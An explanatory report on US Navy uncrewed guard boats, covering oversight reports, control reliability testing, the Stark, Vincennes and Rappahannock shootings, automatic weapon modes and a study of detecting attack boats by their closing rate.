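The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, completed a classified report on the Navy's robotic systems in March 2025, before the accidents. It published an unclassified version, *Navy's Robotic Autonomous Systems*, in June 2026. Navy officials told the auditors that nobody had formally set out who was responsible for what, which caused confusion. The auditors warned that the Navy might not meet the fleet's urgent needs unless its senior leaders acted quickly. They added that a recent reorganisation might address their recommendations, though Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach* reports that the Navy had still not fully carried them out. The published findings concern management and include no figures on the boats' reliability.

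The Congressional Research Service has concentrated on larger vessels, and its *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) explicitly excludes small USVs. For large ones, it suggests that Congress examine how the Navy plans to use and buy them, the risk of delays and technical problems, the effect on industry, and whether uncrewed vessels could cause miscalculation or escalation at sea. The last question applies at least as much to guard boats, because their job is to approach unknown vessels and block their way.

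The report also describes a December 2025 law that requires the propulsion and electrical systems of a medium or large USV to run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance before the Navy accepts the vessel. The law does not require this test for small USVs. The test can take place on land, so it would show that an engine keeps running but not that a boat turns or stops when it should.

Part of the report is already out of date because the Navy has cancelled the programme it describes, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. The U.S. Navy (2026) announced in May that companies would instead bring finished medium-sized vessels to be tested at sea, and that only those that passed could compete for production. *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026) reported the first big order in September, and *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported that a medium uncrewed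 surface vessel deployed for the first time in October.

Small USVs came up at the Senate hearing in April 2026, where the main complaint was that the Navy was too slow. Senator Rick Scott, the chairman, said that the Pentagon's Replicator drone programme had forced the Navy into a one-time purchase of small USVs, and that a year earlier the Navy had planned to cut the effort to nothing. Companies had told him they did not know what the Navy wanted them to build. Senator Roger Wicker asked why the Navy had stopped funding the boats. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque replied that the Navy had received them for experiments and some operational needs, and was now writing requirements for the types it needed.

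Congress provided $3.6 billion for USVs in a 2025 law, according to Scott. Defense Daily's *Spending Plan Outlines How Navy Seeks To Expand UUV Production* reports that more than $1.5 billion of the law's funds will expand production of small USVs, but that the Pentagon's top-level plan does not explain how.

A few years earlier, the defence committees in Congress had the opposite fear, that the Navy was allowing too little time to develop the technology for large USVs and work out how to use them. They made the Navy slow down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2023). Nobody at the 2026 hearing mentioned the collision or the capsizing, and the word "safety" does not appear in the transcript.

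### Steering and stopping before weapons

A one-way attack boat is a weapon that reaches its target by steering. The USV in Channel Islands Harbor unintentionally started its engine and surged forward, which is what a GARC like the one that hit the Peleliu would do at the start of an attack. A live warhead should have separate safety devices, and no sensible crew would arm one in a harbour. But a crew can rely on an order to call off an attack only to the extent that the boat has reliably responded to such orders before.

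A gun depends on the same connections. If a supervisor withdraws permission to fire, the message has to pass from the control station through the autonomy software to the weapon. A breakdown like the one Reuters's source described could stop that message from arriving, just as it could stop an order to cut the engine.

When one boat stops, it also has to be safe for the rest of the group. In July, one boat ran into another that was lying still. On the James River in 2014, a boat that lost contact stopped automatically. A boat that does this in a tight ring around a moving ship may lie in the path of the next guard boat or of the ship. At 22 knots a GARC covers about 11 metres a second, so if it takes three seconds to detect a stopped neighbour, it travels about 34 metres before it begins to turn.

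Testing in this order also helps evaluators identify the cause of a failure. Suppose an armed guard boat heads straight for a fishing boat during a trial. The software may have mistaken the fishing boat for an attacker, which calls for better recognition, or it may have identified the boat correctly but failed to turn away, which calls for better controls. Unless the evaluators already know that the guard boat goes where its software sends it, they cannot tell which fault occurred, and any error rate for identification would be meaningless.

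Showing that the controls are reliable takes many hours of running. If dangerous failures of control happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours of running is

P = e^(−λT)

Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives λ = 3/T, approximately. So after 3,000 hours without a failure, the Navy could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000 hours. But six guard boats around a ship operate for a combined 144 hours a day, so at one failure in 1,000 hours the ship's crew would see about one a week.

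The hours also have to be run in conditions that resemble real service. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), which is about new vessels in general, calls realistic testing critical to knowing whether a vessel can cope with an adversary. Hours in calm, closed water would count for little, and the count would have to restart after a major software change. With 300 boats, the Navy would need only ten hours from each to reach 3,000. The Navy's public accounts of the GARC do not give the hours run so far or the number of failures.

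## Why commanders keep the decision to fire, from Stark and Vincennes to Phalanx

Reliable controls would ensure that a guard boat goes where its supervisor sends it, but would leave open who should decide whether it shoots. Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show that people can be wrong both when they hold fire and when they shoot. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark did not defend their ship against an Iraqi aircraft, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner while fighting Iranian small boats, killing 290 people. People made the decisions in both cases, although both ships carried weapons that could fire automatically.

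### USS Stark: eight minutes without a shot

Iran and Iraq had been at war for more than six years and were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. The Stark was patrolling international waters, outside the war zones both countries had declared. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released a censored copy of its investigation, which Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led. The U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report* describes the investigation as more authoritative than a parallel inquiry in Congress, because Sharp's team cross-examined all the participants, while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

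The Stark's crew had plenty of warning. In February, staff officers had told them that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. On 16 May the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, attended a briefing on recent Iraqi flights. The next evening an American radar aircraft tracked an Iraqi Mirage heading south in the pattern Iraqi pilots flew when attacking ships, and another American ship passed the reports to the Stark. At about 20:15 Brindel told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who was in charge of the control room, to watch the Mirage closely.

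The Stark's own radar picked up the Mirage at about 21:01. Two minutes later, when the aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked to send the standard radio warning, and Moncrief told him to wait. The watch expected it to fly past. At 21:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship from 32.5 miles away, well within the range of its Exocet anti-ship missiles, and nobody in the control room noticed.

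Moncrief saw the turn at about 21:07, roughly when the pilot fired the first missile. An ensign telephoned the captain's cabin, but nobody answered. The technician who operated the Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, had gone to the toilet a quarter of an hour earlier. The ship's second-in-command had come in to discuss administrative matters and was sitting at the weapons console, so the ensign had to ask him to move.

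Stark's crew first radioed a warning to the pilot at 21:08. They armed the decoy launchers and locked a fire-control radar onto the aircraft, but they had fired no weapons by the time two Exocets hit the ship, the first at about 21:09 and the second less than half a minute later.

The automatic tracker for the ship's air-search radar was not working, and the Phalanx had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire. Brindel later said that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Equipment faults cannot be the main explanation, because a sailor tracked the Mirage continuously from 21:01 until the first missile hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp concluded the ship's combat system could have prevented the first hit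 if it had been used properly.

The crew's orders also allowed them to fire. Their rules of engagement required them to protect the ship and stated that American forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The crew had the information, weapons and authority to defend the ship, but acted too late.

### USS Vincennes: an airliner mistaken for a fighter

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses the Vincennes's data tapes to reconstruct the disaster almost second by second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and two more senior officers added their own comments. The U.S. military was investigating its own error, and Iran did not provide the wreckage or flight recorder.

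The fight with the boats came first, on the morning of 3 July 1988. Thirteen boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. The Vincennes sent a helicopter to look, and its crew reported at about 06:15 GMT that one group of boats had fired on them. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, was at first prepared to leave the boats alone, but then they began to close on his ships. At 06:39 he asked for permission to fire. His superiors made him check that the boats were not leaving, then gave permission at 06:41. The Vincennes opened fire at 06:43. Approval and preparation took four minutes, enough time for a 40-knot boat to cover about 2.7 nautical miles.

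Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late, at 06:47, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The table shows the aircraft's recorded height alongside events in the control room.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Recorded height | In the Vincennes's control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles | Just after take-off | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
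| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Operators report an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Rogers's staff announce that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; an officer calls out "possible" commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | Rogers decides to wait |
| 06:53 | 15 | About 11,000 ft | Reports that it is descending begin soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the launcher |

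The report of an F-14 came from a transponder code used by Iranian fighters that appeared briefly on one operator's equipment. The airliner never sent that code. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment stayed set to receive replies from around the airport. Fogarty's team thought the equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

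The second error is harder to explain. In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing the whole time. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude. His chief adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on a small display on his own console, but he passed on the petty officer's reports without looking. Navy medical specialists suggested that the cause was stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one explanation unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it.

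A nearby frigate, the Sides, had much the same data as the Vincennes. Some of its crew recognised the aircraft as an airliner, and its captain judged it no threat. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* used this to show that the data could be read correctly. But the captain of the Sides had an easier decision, partly because the aircraft was on course to pass his ship but was heading straight for the Vincennes.

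Rogers learned of a possible air threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the boats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, which threw books and equipment onto the control-room floor. When the ship fired its first missile, the airliner was about 95 seconds' flying time away, about as long as a 40-knot boat takes to cover the last nautical mile to its target.

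The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone had settled the issue, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and not answering its warnings. If Crowe was right, better displays would probably not have saved the aircraft. But Fogarty's team wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

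Fogarty's team also listed the attack on the Stark among the considerations behind Rogers's decision to fire. After that attack, American commanders had received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait until somebody shot at them. Rules meant to keep ships from firing too late can make them more likely to fire by mistake.

### Who answered for the deaths

Sharp's board recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. The Navy instead reprimanded both men and let them leave the service after they accepted responsibility. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the admiral who decided their punishment considered what the officers had done to save the ship after the attack.

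Before that decision, an official had told the Los Angeles Times that "the commanding officer is responsible for his ship" (*Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*). In practice, Brindel answered for the inaction of his control room crew, although he was not in the room and they had not told him that they had the Mirage on radar.

Nobody on the Vincennes received lasting punishment. Fogarty found no negligence. Crist sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for not checking what he told the captain, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed. Carlucci mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near a gunfight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the United States apologised and said it would offer compensation to the victims' families.

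The circumstances were very different, since only the crew of the Vincennes were in a gunfight. Even so, the Navy ended careers over a failure to shoot and cleared a crew that shot down an airliner, which gives captains a reason to fire when in doubt.

### What Phalanx and Aegis can do automatically

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun with its own radar, which American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Its modes differ in how much control they leave to the operator. In stand-by, the gun has power but does not search for targets. In manual anti-air mode, it finds and tracks targets, but an operator must give the command to fire. In automatic anti-air mode, it also fires by itself on anything that meets its criteria. A "hold fire" control stops it from shooting but lets it keep searching and tracking.

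Those criteria mainly concern movement, such as an object's speed and whether it is heading for the ship. A few days after the attack on the Stark, an unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times that crews could program the gun to look only for certain things, such as an object moving at the speed of a rocket (*Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). These criteria describe missiles well, but an aircraft flying fast toward the ship can also meet them.

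The captain decides when the crew may use these modes, and the watch in the control room selects them. The Stark's Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout the attack. Sharp's team noted that neither Moncrief nor the senior technician on watch switched it even to manual anti-air mode. During the Vincennes's battle, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so a person still had to release it.

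Aegis, the ship-wide combat system on the Vincennes, combines a powerful radar with computers, displays and missiles, and can track many aircraft at once. Officers can enter rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, that set how the computers treat a contact with a given speed, height, course or transponder code. Some rules only label a contact or raise an alarm. In its most automatic setting, Aegis can also launch missiles at contacts that match a rule unless someone stops it, which puts the crew on the loop rather than in it. The public version of Fogarty's report does not include the rules in force on the Vincennes.

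Rogers, not Aegis, decided to fire at Flight 655. The missile supervisor asked another officer to confirm the order aloud, and Rogers turned the firing key. People were in the loop at several points, but they all believed the same false report, so the extra confirmation did not catch the error.

### When Phalanx hit the wrong thing

Phalanx guns have also caused accidents. In October 1989 the gun on USS El Paso shot down a target drone in an exercise and then fired at it again as it fell. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, radar-reflecting material that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. A few rounds hit the Missouri.

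In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft with its Phalanx during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing the target the crew was supposed to hit. Both airmen ejected and survived. By the usual account, an officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach, so the accident was at least partly human error.

In the first two accidents, the gun fired at something with a friendly ship behind it. Better target recognition alone would not have prevented them. The gun would also have needed the position of every nearby ship, so that it could hold its fire when one was in the way.

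### Why a Phalanx is a narrower case than a guard boat

Navies have trusted automatic guns for decades, as supporters of armed autonomous boats can fairly point out, but a Phalanx fires at missiles, which carry no people and cannot surrender or turn back after a warning. Very little innocent traffic flies straight at a warship at almost the speed of sound. A guard boat meets crewed fishing boats, yachts and police launches, some of which are as fast as an attacker.

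A guard boat also faces much less time pressure. An Exocet travels at roughly 300 metres a second, so it covers its last nautical mile in about six seconds, while a 40-knot boat takes 90. No crew could find a missile, discuss it and approve a shot in six seconds. Ninety seconds is short, but it is enough for a person who is already watching the boat to decide whether to fire.

The Phalanx is also on the ship it protects. The officer who switches it to automatic mode can see which friendly ships and aircraft are nearby, can stop it without a radio link, and is at risk if it fails. A guard boat's gun may be several miles from its supervisor, who has to judge the scene through a camera and stop the gun by radio.

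The Navy treats the two kinds of target differently even when it uses the same gun. Later versions of Phalanx have a thermal camera and can fire at small boats, but an operator picks out the boat on a screen.

The attack on the Stark is a good argument for switching on automatic defences against missiles early, but not for letting software fire at boats with people aboard. Putting the Phalanx in automatic mode at 21:05 would have let the gun shoot down whatever the Iraqi pilot fired, without anyone having to decide whether to kill him. Even that might not have saved the ship, because the gun had a fault and the crew never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

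### The commanders' reasons and the replies

Officers and others who want a person to decide when a guard boat fires have six main reasons. Sharp's and Fogarty's investigations are relevant to most of them, although neither was about uncrewed boats.

The most basic reason is responsibility. A captain answers for the people the ship kills, and few captains would want to answer for a shot they did not choose. Supporters of delegation reply that captains already do this. Brindel lost his career over what others failed to do, and Rogers acted on reports he had no time to check. A captain who switches on an automatic mode also makes a decision, and investigators can ask whether it was reasonable. They might even find it easier to establish what happened, since the Vincennes's computers recorded the airliner's altitude accurately while several of the crew misremembered it.

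But a captain who switches on a mode is deciding about a type of target in a type of situation, before seeing the particular boat. A captain can reasonably do that for missiles, because almost every object that fits the description is a missile. If many of the boats that fit the description are harmless, the captain is accepting in advance that some bystanders will be killed.

The second reason is that identification is uncertain. The Vincennes provides the best argument both for and against delegating more to computers. People misread correct data, and software that compared the reported height with the recorded height would have exposed the error. However, the computers recorded the aircraft's movements correctly but did not identify it. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify a type of aircraft, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment".

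A program that fired at every "unknown, assumed enemy" aircraft that kept closing and ignored warnings would also have shot down Flight 655. A stricter program might have spared it because it was climbing and sending a civil transponder code. But Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and flew along civil air routes, so an attacker could have exploited that rule. The case is a better argument for using software to check what people report than for letting software decide whether to fire. Software would have even less information about small boats, which have no altitude to measure and often no transponder.

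Escalation is the third concern. On 3 July 1988 less than 40 minutes passed between the report of shots at the helicopter and the destruction of the airliner. Rogers had to ask for permission to fire on the boats, and his superiors checked whether the boats were leaving. Software could make the same check, but it could not judge whether sinking a boat that day was worth the risk of a wider war. Warnings can also do harm. In June 1988 the crew of another American warship, the Halyburton, ordered a British airliner to turn near Dubai, and its pilot obeyed and nearly collided with another civil aircraft. A guard boat that forces a ferry to swerve in a crowded channel could cause a collision without firing.

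The opposing argument is that waiting for approval can also get people killed, as it might have if the Iranian boats had been closer to the Vincennes. This argument is strong for a crewed ship under attack but weaker for an uncrewed guard boat. Rogers had to protect the people aboard the helicopter near the Iranian boats. If an uncrewed boat had drawn the fire instead, he could have let it take a few hits, or even lost it, while he found out what the other side wanted. Uncrewed boats let a commander wait longer before firing, if they meet the other craft far enough from the ship.

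The fourth reason is friendly fire. The Phalanx accidents show that it is a real danger, and a ring of guard boats would increase it. Six boats spaced evenly around a ship, 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) away from it, are the same distance from their neighbours. A heavy machine-gun bullet can travel more than 6 kilometres, so each boat would have the ship and at least two other guard boats within range. Shots fired at an attacker inside the ring could hit them.

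People make this mistake too. American authorities treated the Iraqi strike on the Stark as unintentional, whatever the pilot thought he was attacking. Software could prevent some of these accidents better than a gunner, because it can block any shot whose path comes too close to a known friendly position. But the boats exchange their positions by radio, so if an enemy jams it, the software loses the up-to-date positions it needs to block those shots.

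Fifth, testing cannot cover everything a boat will meet. Before the Vincennes reached the Gulf, its crew had practised against fast boats and suicide aircraft, completed three exercises on the rules of engagement, and picked out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic in the Philippines. The Navy gave them its highest readiness rating, but none of this prepared them for a stray radio signal, a jammed gun and a late airliner within seven minutes. Software may face equally unusual combinations, and it cannot pause to consider whether something is wrong.

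Those who would let software decide to fire reply that the people in this example failed despite their training. Engineers can run software through thousands of simulated encounters, correct a fault once and install the correction on every boat. No navy can train a crew that thoroughly. But a fault that the simulations miss will also be on every boat. On the Vincennes, one officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and some of the crew of the Sides judged it correctly. Six guard boats with the same software and similar data would probably all make the same mistake.

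Finally, an enemy might hack or capture a boat. Neither investigation provides direct evidence on this, since both ships had crews aboard. An intruder could turn a boat's gun on the ship it protects, and anyone who captures a boat can study its software to learn what it doesn't treat as a threat. Supporters of delegation can reply that requiring a person's approval offers limited protection, since an enemy can forge the approval or jam the signal. A boat that needs no approval is harder to stop by jamming, but if an enemy tampers with its software, it can fire without anyone's approval.

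### Saturation, and what is worth delegating

The strongest general argument for delegation is that people cannot follow everything at once. Rogers was fighting at least two groups of boats, with a helicopter in the air and two other American ships to command. He regarded the boats as the most immediate threat and left the aircraft to an adviser. Fogarty's team observed that naval weapons could "reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". A swarm attack is meant to put a crew in this position.

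Rogers had time to fire, but he lacked the time and attention to find out what the aircraft was. Guard boats that steered themselves, spread out and blocked the Iranian boats without detailed orders might have given him some of that time. On this view, a navy should delegate as many other tasks as it can so that the captain can concentrate on identifying contacts and deciding whether to fire. The gain would disappear if the guard boats sent the control room a stream of alarms and requests.

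Letting software control individual shots makes most sense when more attackers arrive than a crew can judge one by one. Even then, a commander could first confirm that an attack is under way and allow automatic fire only in a certain area for a few minutes. Crews use the Phalanx in much the same way. A person decides when to allow the gun to fire, and software controls when it shoots.

### How much officers trust automatic weapons

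There is less evidence that commanders distrust autonomous weapons than that rules keep people in charge of them. Rear Admiral Klunder and BAE Systems promised to keep a person in charge, but this was the policy of organisations developing or selling the boats, not the opinion of the captains who would use them. Robert Brizzolara expected to have to win commanding officers' trust, but he did not describe any resistance.

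No captain in the trials described in earlier sections had a guard boat that could fire without approval, so none had the chance to refuse to use one. The crew of the Vincennes kept its Phalanx ready but on hold in combat, which is documented evidence of caution. Fogarty's report does not give their reason, which may have been distrust, standing orders, or the lack of an incoming missile.

Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at US war colleges about their trust in weapons that use artificial intelligence. His results suggest that their trust depends on what a weapon is for and how closely people supervise it, and that an officer may support adopting a weapon without fully trusting it. These findings fit the way crews have used Phalanx, but the surveys asked about hypothetical weapons, and the officers answering them were not under pressure to protect a crew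 from a fast-approaching boat.

The testimony from the Vincennes shows that distrust of machines is not always good judgement. The air-warfare adviser told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything" to him, because he reacted to people he had worked with and considered reliable. Rogers relied on the adviser in the same way, and both men trusted experienced colleagues over a display that was correct.

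## Telling an attack boat from a fishing boat

On the afternoon of 16 July 2012, American sailors aboard the refuelling ship USNS Rappahannock fired a heavy machine gun at a motorboat about 10 miles off the port of Jebel Ali, near Dubai. The boat was the Tharath, an Emirati fishing boat carrying six Indians and two Emiratis. The bullets killed one of the Indians, 29-year-old A. Sekar, and wounded three others.

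The Rappahannock was the kind of ship that guard boats would escort. It had a civilian crew and few weapons, so the Navy had put a security team with machine guns aboard for its time in the Gulf, where Iranian fast boats were a constant threat.

### The shooting off Jebel Ali

Badam's *Double probe into US Navy sea shooting* gives the timeline that US Central Command released. The security team noticed the boat at 2:50 p.m. Within a minute, it was less than 1,000 metres away and had turned directly towards the ship. The team began warning the boat at 2:51 and then opened fire. The boat passed behind the ship and stopped, less than three minutes after the team first noticed it.

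The Navy published its investigation in 2013, and the Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013) summarises it. The table compares both official versions with what the fishermen said.

| | Central Command, 2012 | Navy investigation, 2013 | The fishermen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat's speed | 20 to 25 knots | More than 28 knots | Slowed to let the ship pass; in another interview, sped up to go around it |
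| Warnings | Non-lethal warnings from about 1,000 m | A laser, then tracer shots | None |
| Position | 137 m away when the team fired | Within 23 m at its closest | Already behind the ship when the firing began |

The official figures for time and distance are roughly consistent. According to Iran Times, the Navy said online that the team began warning the boat at about 900 yards and fired about 60 seconds later, at 100 yards. A boat covering 800 yards in a minute travels at about 24 knots. At that speed, a boat 137 metres away would hit the ship in 11 seconds.

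Official accounts of the warnings differ. gCaptain reported that an unnamed official told Bloomberg on the day of the incident that the crew had used voice, radio and light signals. According to the investigation, the team used only the laser and the warning shots, and the Navy said there had been no time for other methods.

The survivors insisted that nobody had warned them, but one of them, Muthu Muniraj, gave two accounts of the boat's movements. He told Badam that the crew slowed down to let the ship pass and came under fire after crossing behind it. He told Reuters that "we were speeding up to try and go around them", according to NDTV's *Indian fishermen survived a hail of gunfire from US boat*. Both could be true if the boat slowed first and then sped up. A boat passing close behind a moving ship has to point almost straight at it for a while, which looks to the ship's crew like the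 start of an attack.

Both sides may have been honest about the warnings. Fishermen heading home in bright sunlight could miss a laser, and over the noise of an engine they might not realise that somebody was firing warning shots. But the Navy was investigating its own sailors, without help from the Emirati authorities, and Dubai's police chief believed the fishermen. He said the boat had been on its proper course and called the shooting a "clear misjudgment".

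The investigators decided that the sailors had acted within their rules of engagement. According to The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai*, they inferred hostile intent from the boat's speed, its apparent collision course and its failure to respond to two warnings. The boat was full of fishermen, yet all three were true of it, or seemed to be. The crew of the Vincennes had likewise treated an airliner's silence as a sign of hostile intent.

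The investigation also found that a gunner had opened fire moments before the order to fire, and the Navy accepted this as self-defence. An electronic lock on a guard boat's gun would prevent it from firing until the boat's supervisor approved, but a lock would have made little difference here because the order followed almost immediately.

The sailors did not face an Emirati court, because the Navy said they were on official duty aboard a ship with sovereign immunity. The United States paid 500,000 rupees (about $9,000) to Sekar's family and a tenth of that to each of the wounded men. The Navy also expanded its security escorts for ships heading into port, and Emirati officials working with it handed out flyers in five languages to warn boats away from naval vessels. India's Ministry of External Affairs, in *Firing on Indian Fishermen off Dubai Coast* (2012), urged navies to become more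 aware of the civilian and fishing vessels around them.

Holding fire would have carried a risk too. In 2004 a dhow, a traditional wooden boat common in the Gulf, exploded and killed three servicemen from USS Firebolt who were patrolling near an oil platform. But crews do not always shoot at boats that come close. In January 2008 Iranian fast boats came within 500 yards of American warships and nobody fired.

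A similar mistake happened five months before the Rappahannock's, also in 2012. Italian marines guarding the merchant ship Enrica Lexie fired at a boat off southern India, allegedly killing two fishermen, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy releases image of the small motor vessel fired upon* (2012).

### What a guard boat can observe

A guard boat could get closer to a craft like the Tharath than the ship's sailors did before they fired, and its cameras and radar would give a supervisor more information. But everything these sensors can measure has both an innocent and a hostile explanation.

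- **Shape.** The Navy's first statement called the Tharath a "small, white pleasure craft", according to *Navy Supply Ship Fires on Vessel Off Dubai* (2012). A better camera might have corrected that, but recognising a fishing boat does not settle the matter. The Houthis have put explosives in real fishing boats.
- **Heat.** An infrared camera can show a warm engine and warm bodies. A speeding boat with no warm bodies may be a one-way attack boat, or its crew may be inside the wheelhouse. In a Gulf summer, the deck can be as warm as the people standing on it. Warm bodies prove little, since the men who attacked the Cole were alive until the explosion.
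- **Speed and course.** Radar measures both well. But fishermen also hurry home, and a ship may lie between them and the harbour.
- **Identification signals.** Transponders are optional for small craft. Where a boat has one, Reifschneider notes, somebody types in the name and vessel type by hand, so both are unreliable, and some crews falsify them.
- **Response to warnings.** This is the most useful clue, because it depends on what the other skipper decides to do. It is also the one that misled the Rappahannock's sailors, if the fishermen really did not notice the warnings.

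Flags have the same limits. In June 2026 a drone struck the Turkish fishing boat Duru 67 off Crimea, and the Turkish Coast Guard said one sailor died and four were wounded (Associated Press' *Turkish-flagged fishing boat is attacked in the Black Sea* (2026)). One survivor said the boat had its flag up. Nobody claimed the attack, but another survivor said the coastguard had told the crew that a Ukrainian drone hit them "by mistake" (Arab News' *Black Sea drone attacks spell terror for Turkish sailors* (2026)). If both survivors are right, a visible flag did not prevent the error.

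Several clues are better than one only if they are independent. A fisherman in a hurry is moving fast, may be heading towards the ship and may not hear a loudspeaker over his engine, so a supervisor could see three warning signs that all have the same harmless cause.

### Comparing a boat's motion with its appearance

Reifschneider tested a way to combine two of these clues. A camera identifies the type of approaching vessel, radar measures how it moves, and software flags a boat that moves unusually for its type. He designed the method for shore cameras protecting a port or an anchored ship, not for guard boats at sea.

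No recordings of real USV attacks are publicly available, so he simulated attacks using harmless traffic. He used transponder records from a week in June 2023 off the US coasts, covering 153,811 voyages by 30,053 vessels, and chose berths and anchorages in five port regions as the places to protect. Each simulated attack began with a real vessel's recorded approach. At a chosen distance from the protected place, he replaced the rest of the track with a constant-speed run towards that place, adding the small irregularities found in real tracks. The track before that point was real and harmless, so any alarm during it was false.

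He then compared two checks:

- The speed check flags a boat that is moving faster than nearly all harmless boats of its type do near the protected place.
- The closing-rate check flags a boat whose distance from the protected place is shrinking unusually fast for its type.

Suppose a speedboat passes an anchored tanker at 20 knots, a mile away. Despite its speed, the distance between them hardly changes as it goes by. If it turns straight for the tanker, the distance shrinks at 20 knots, and few pleasure boats have a reason to approach like that. Reifschneider used only harmless traffic to set the limits for both checks, aiming for each to flag about 5 per cent of harmless encounters.

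The closing-rate check did much better than the speed check against moderately fast attackers. When boats that looked like pleasure craft made a direct run of 4 nautical miles or less at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of them, while the speed check flagged about 12 per cent. At 30 knots both flagged more than 95 per cent. Each check covers some approaches that the other misses, so Reifschneider recommends using both. These two simple checks beat the more elaborate statistical models he tried, the best of which flagged about 80 per cent of the runs at 15 to 20 knots. Knowing the type of boat helped only modestly, as the closing-rate check flagged 3 to 5 percentage points fewer of those runs when it used one limit for all types.

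The false alarms are a bigger problem. The two checks together flagged 37 of 757 harmless encounters, or 4.9 per cent. Among pleasure craft, the most plausible disguise for a fast attack boat, the rate was 12.3 per cent. The closing-rate check flagged 31 per cent of the harmless vessels whose tracks he used to build the attacks. Those vessels came closer to the protected place than most, so they matter most to a guard force, which would ignore a boat that stays far away.

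A high detection rate also does not guarantee a useful warning. The table shows how the closing-rate check performed against simulated pleasure craft attacking at 42 to 45 knots.

| Distance at which the run began | Length of the run | Runs flagged | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 7.6 min | 99% | 6.1 min |
| 4 nautical miles | 4.9 min | 98% | 3.3 min |
| 2 nautical miles | 2.2 min | 97% | 0.4 min |
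| 1 nautical mile | 0.9 min | 100% | None |

In the last row the check flagged every attacker, but too late for anybody to act. Reifschneider found the same problem with a late turn towards the protected place, which could cut the warning to about a minute or less even after a long approach. The guard boats therefore have to be on station before the software raises an alarm, not waiting alongside the ship. Whoever sets the alarm distances has to base them on how long a response takes.

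A moving ship would complicate the closing-rate check. If a transport steams at 15 knots towards a fishing boat lying still over its nets, the distance between them shrinks at 15 knots even though the fishing boat hasn't moved. The software would have to subtract the ship's own motion, and somebody would have to set new limits using data on traffic around moving ships. The transponder records also leave out small boats that carry no transponder, and a guard boat would meet these constantly.

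The check would probably have flagged the Tharath too, if radar had tracked it for the five to ten minutes that the software needs. The boat was heading for the ship at 20 to 25 knots, well over the limit for either a fishing boat or a pleasure craft. The software would have drawn the sailors' attention to the boat sooner, but it would not have identified the people aboard as fishermen. Reifschneider describes the checks as a way to decide which alerts deserve attention first, not as a basis for stopping vessels automatically.

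### One attacker among a thousand boats

Even a much better check would flag mostly harmless boats if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 boats approach a ship, one of them an attacker, and the software flags 95 per cent of attackers and 2 per cent of harmless boats. It would flag about 20 harmless boats and at most one attacker. These figures are illustrative, and the false-alarm rate is lower than the one Reifschneider found for his two checks together.

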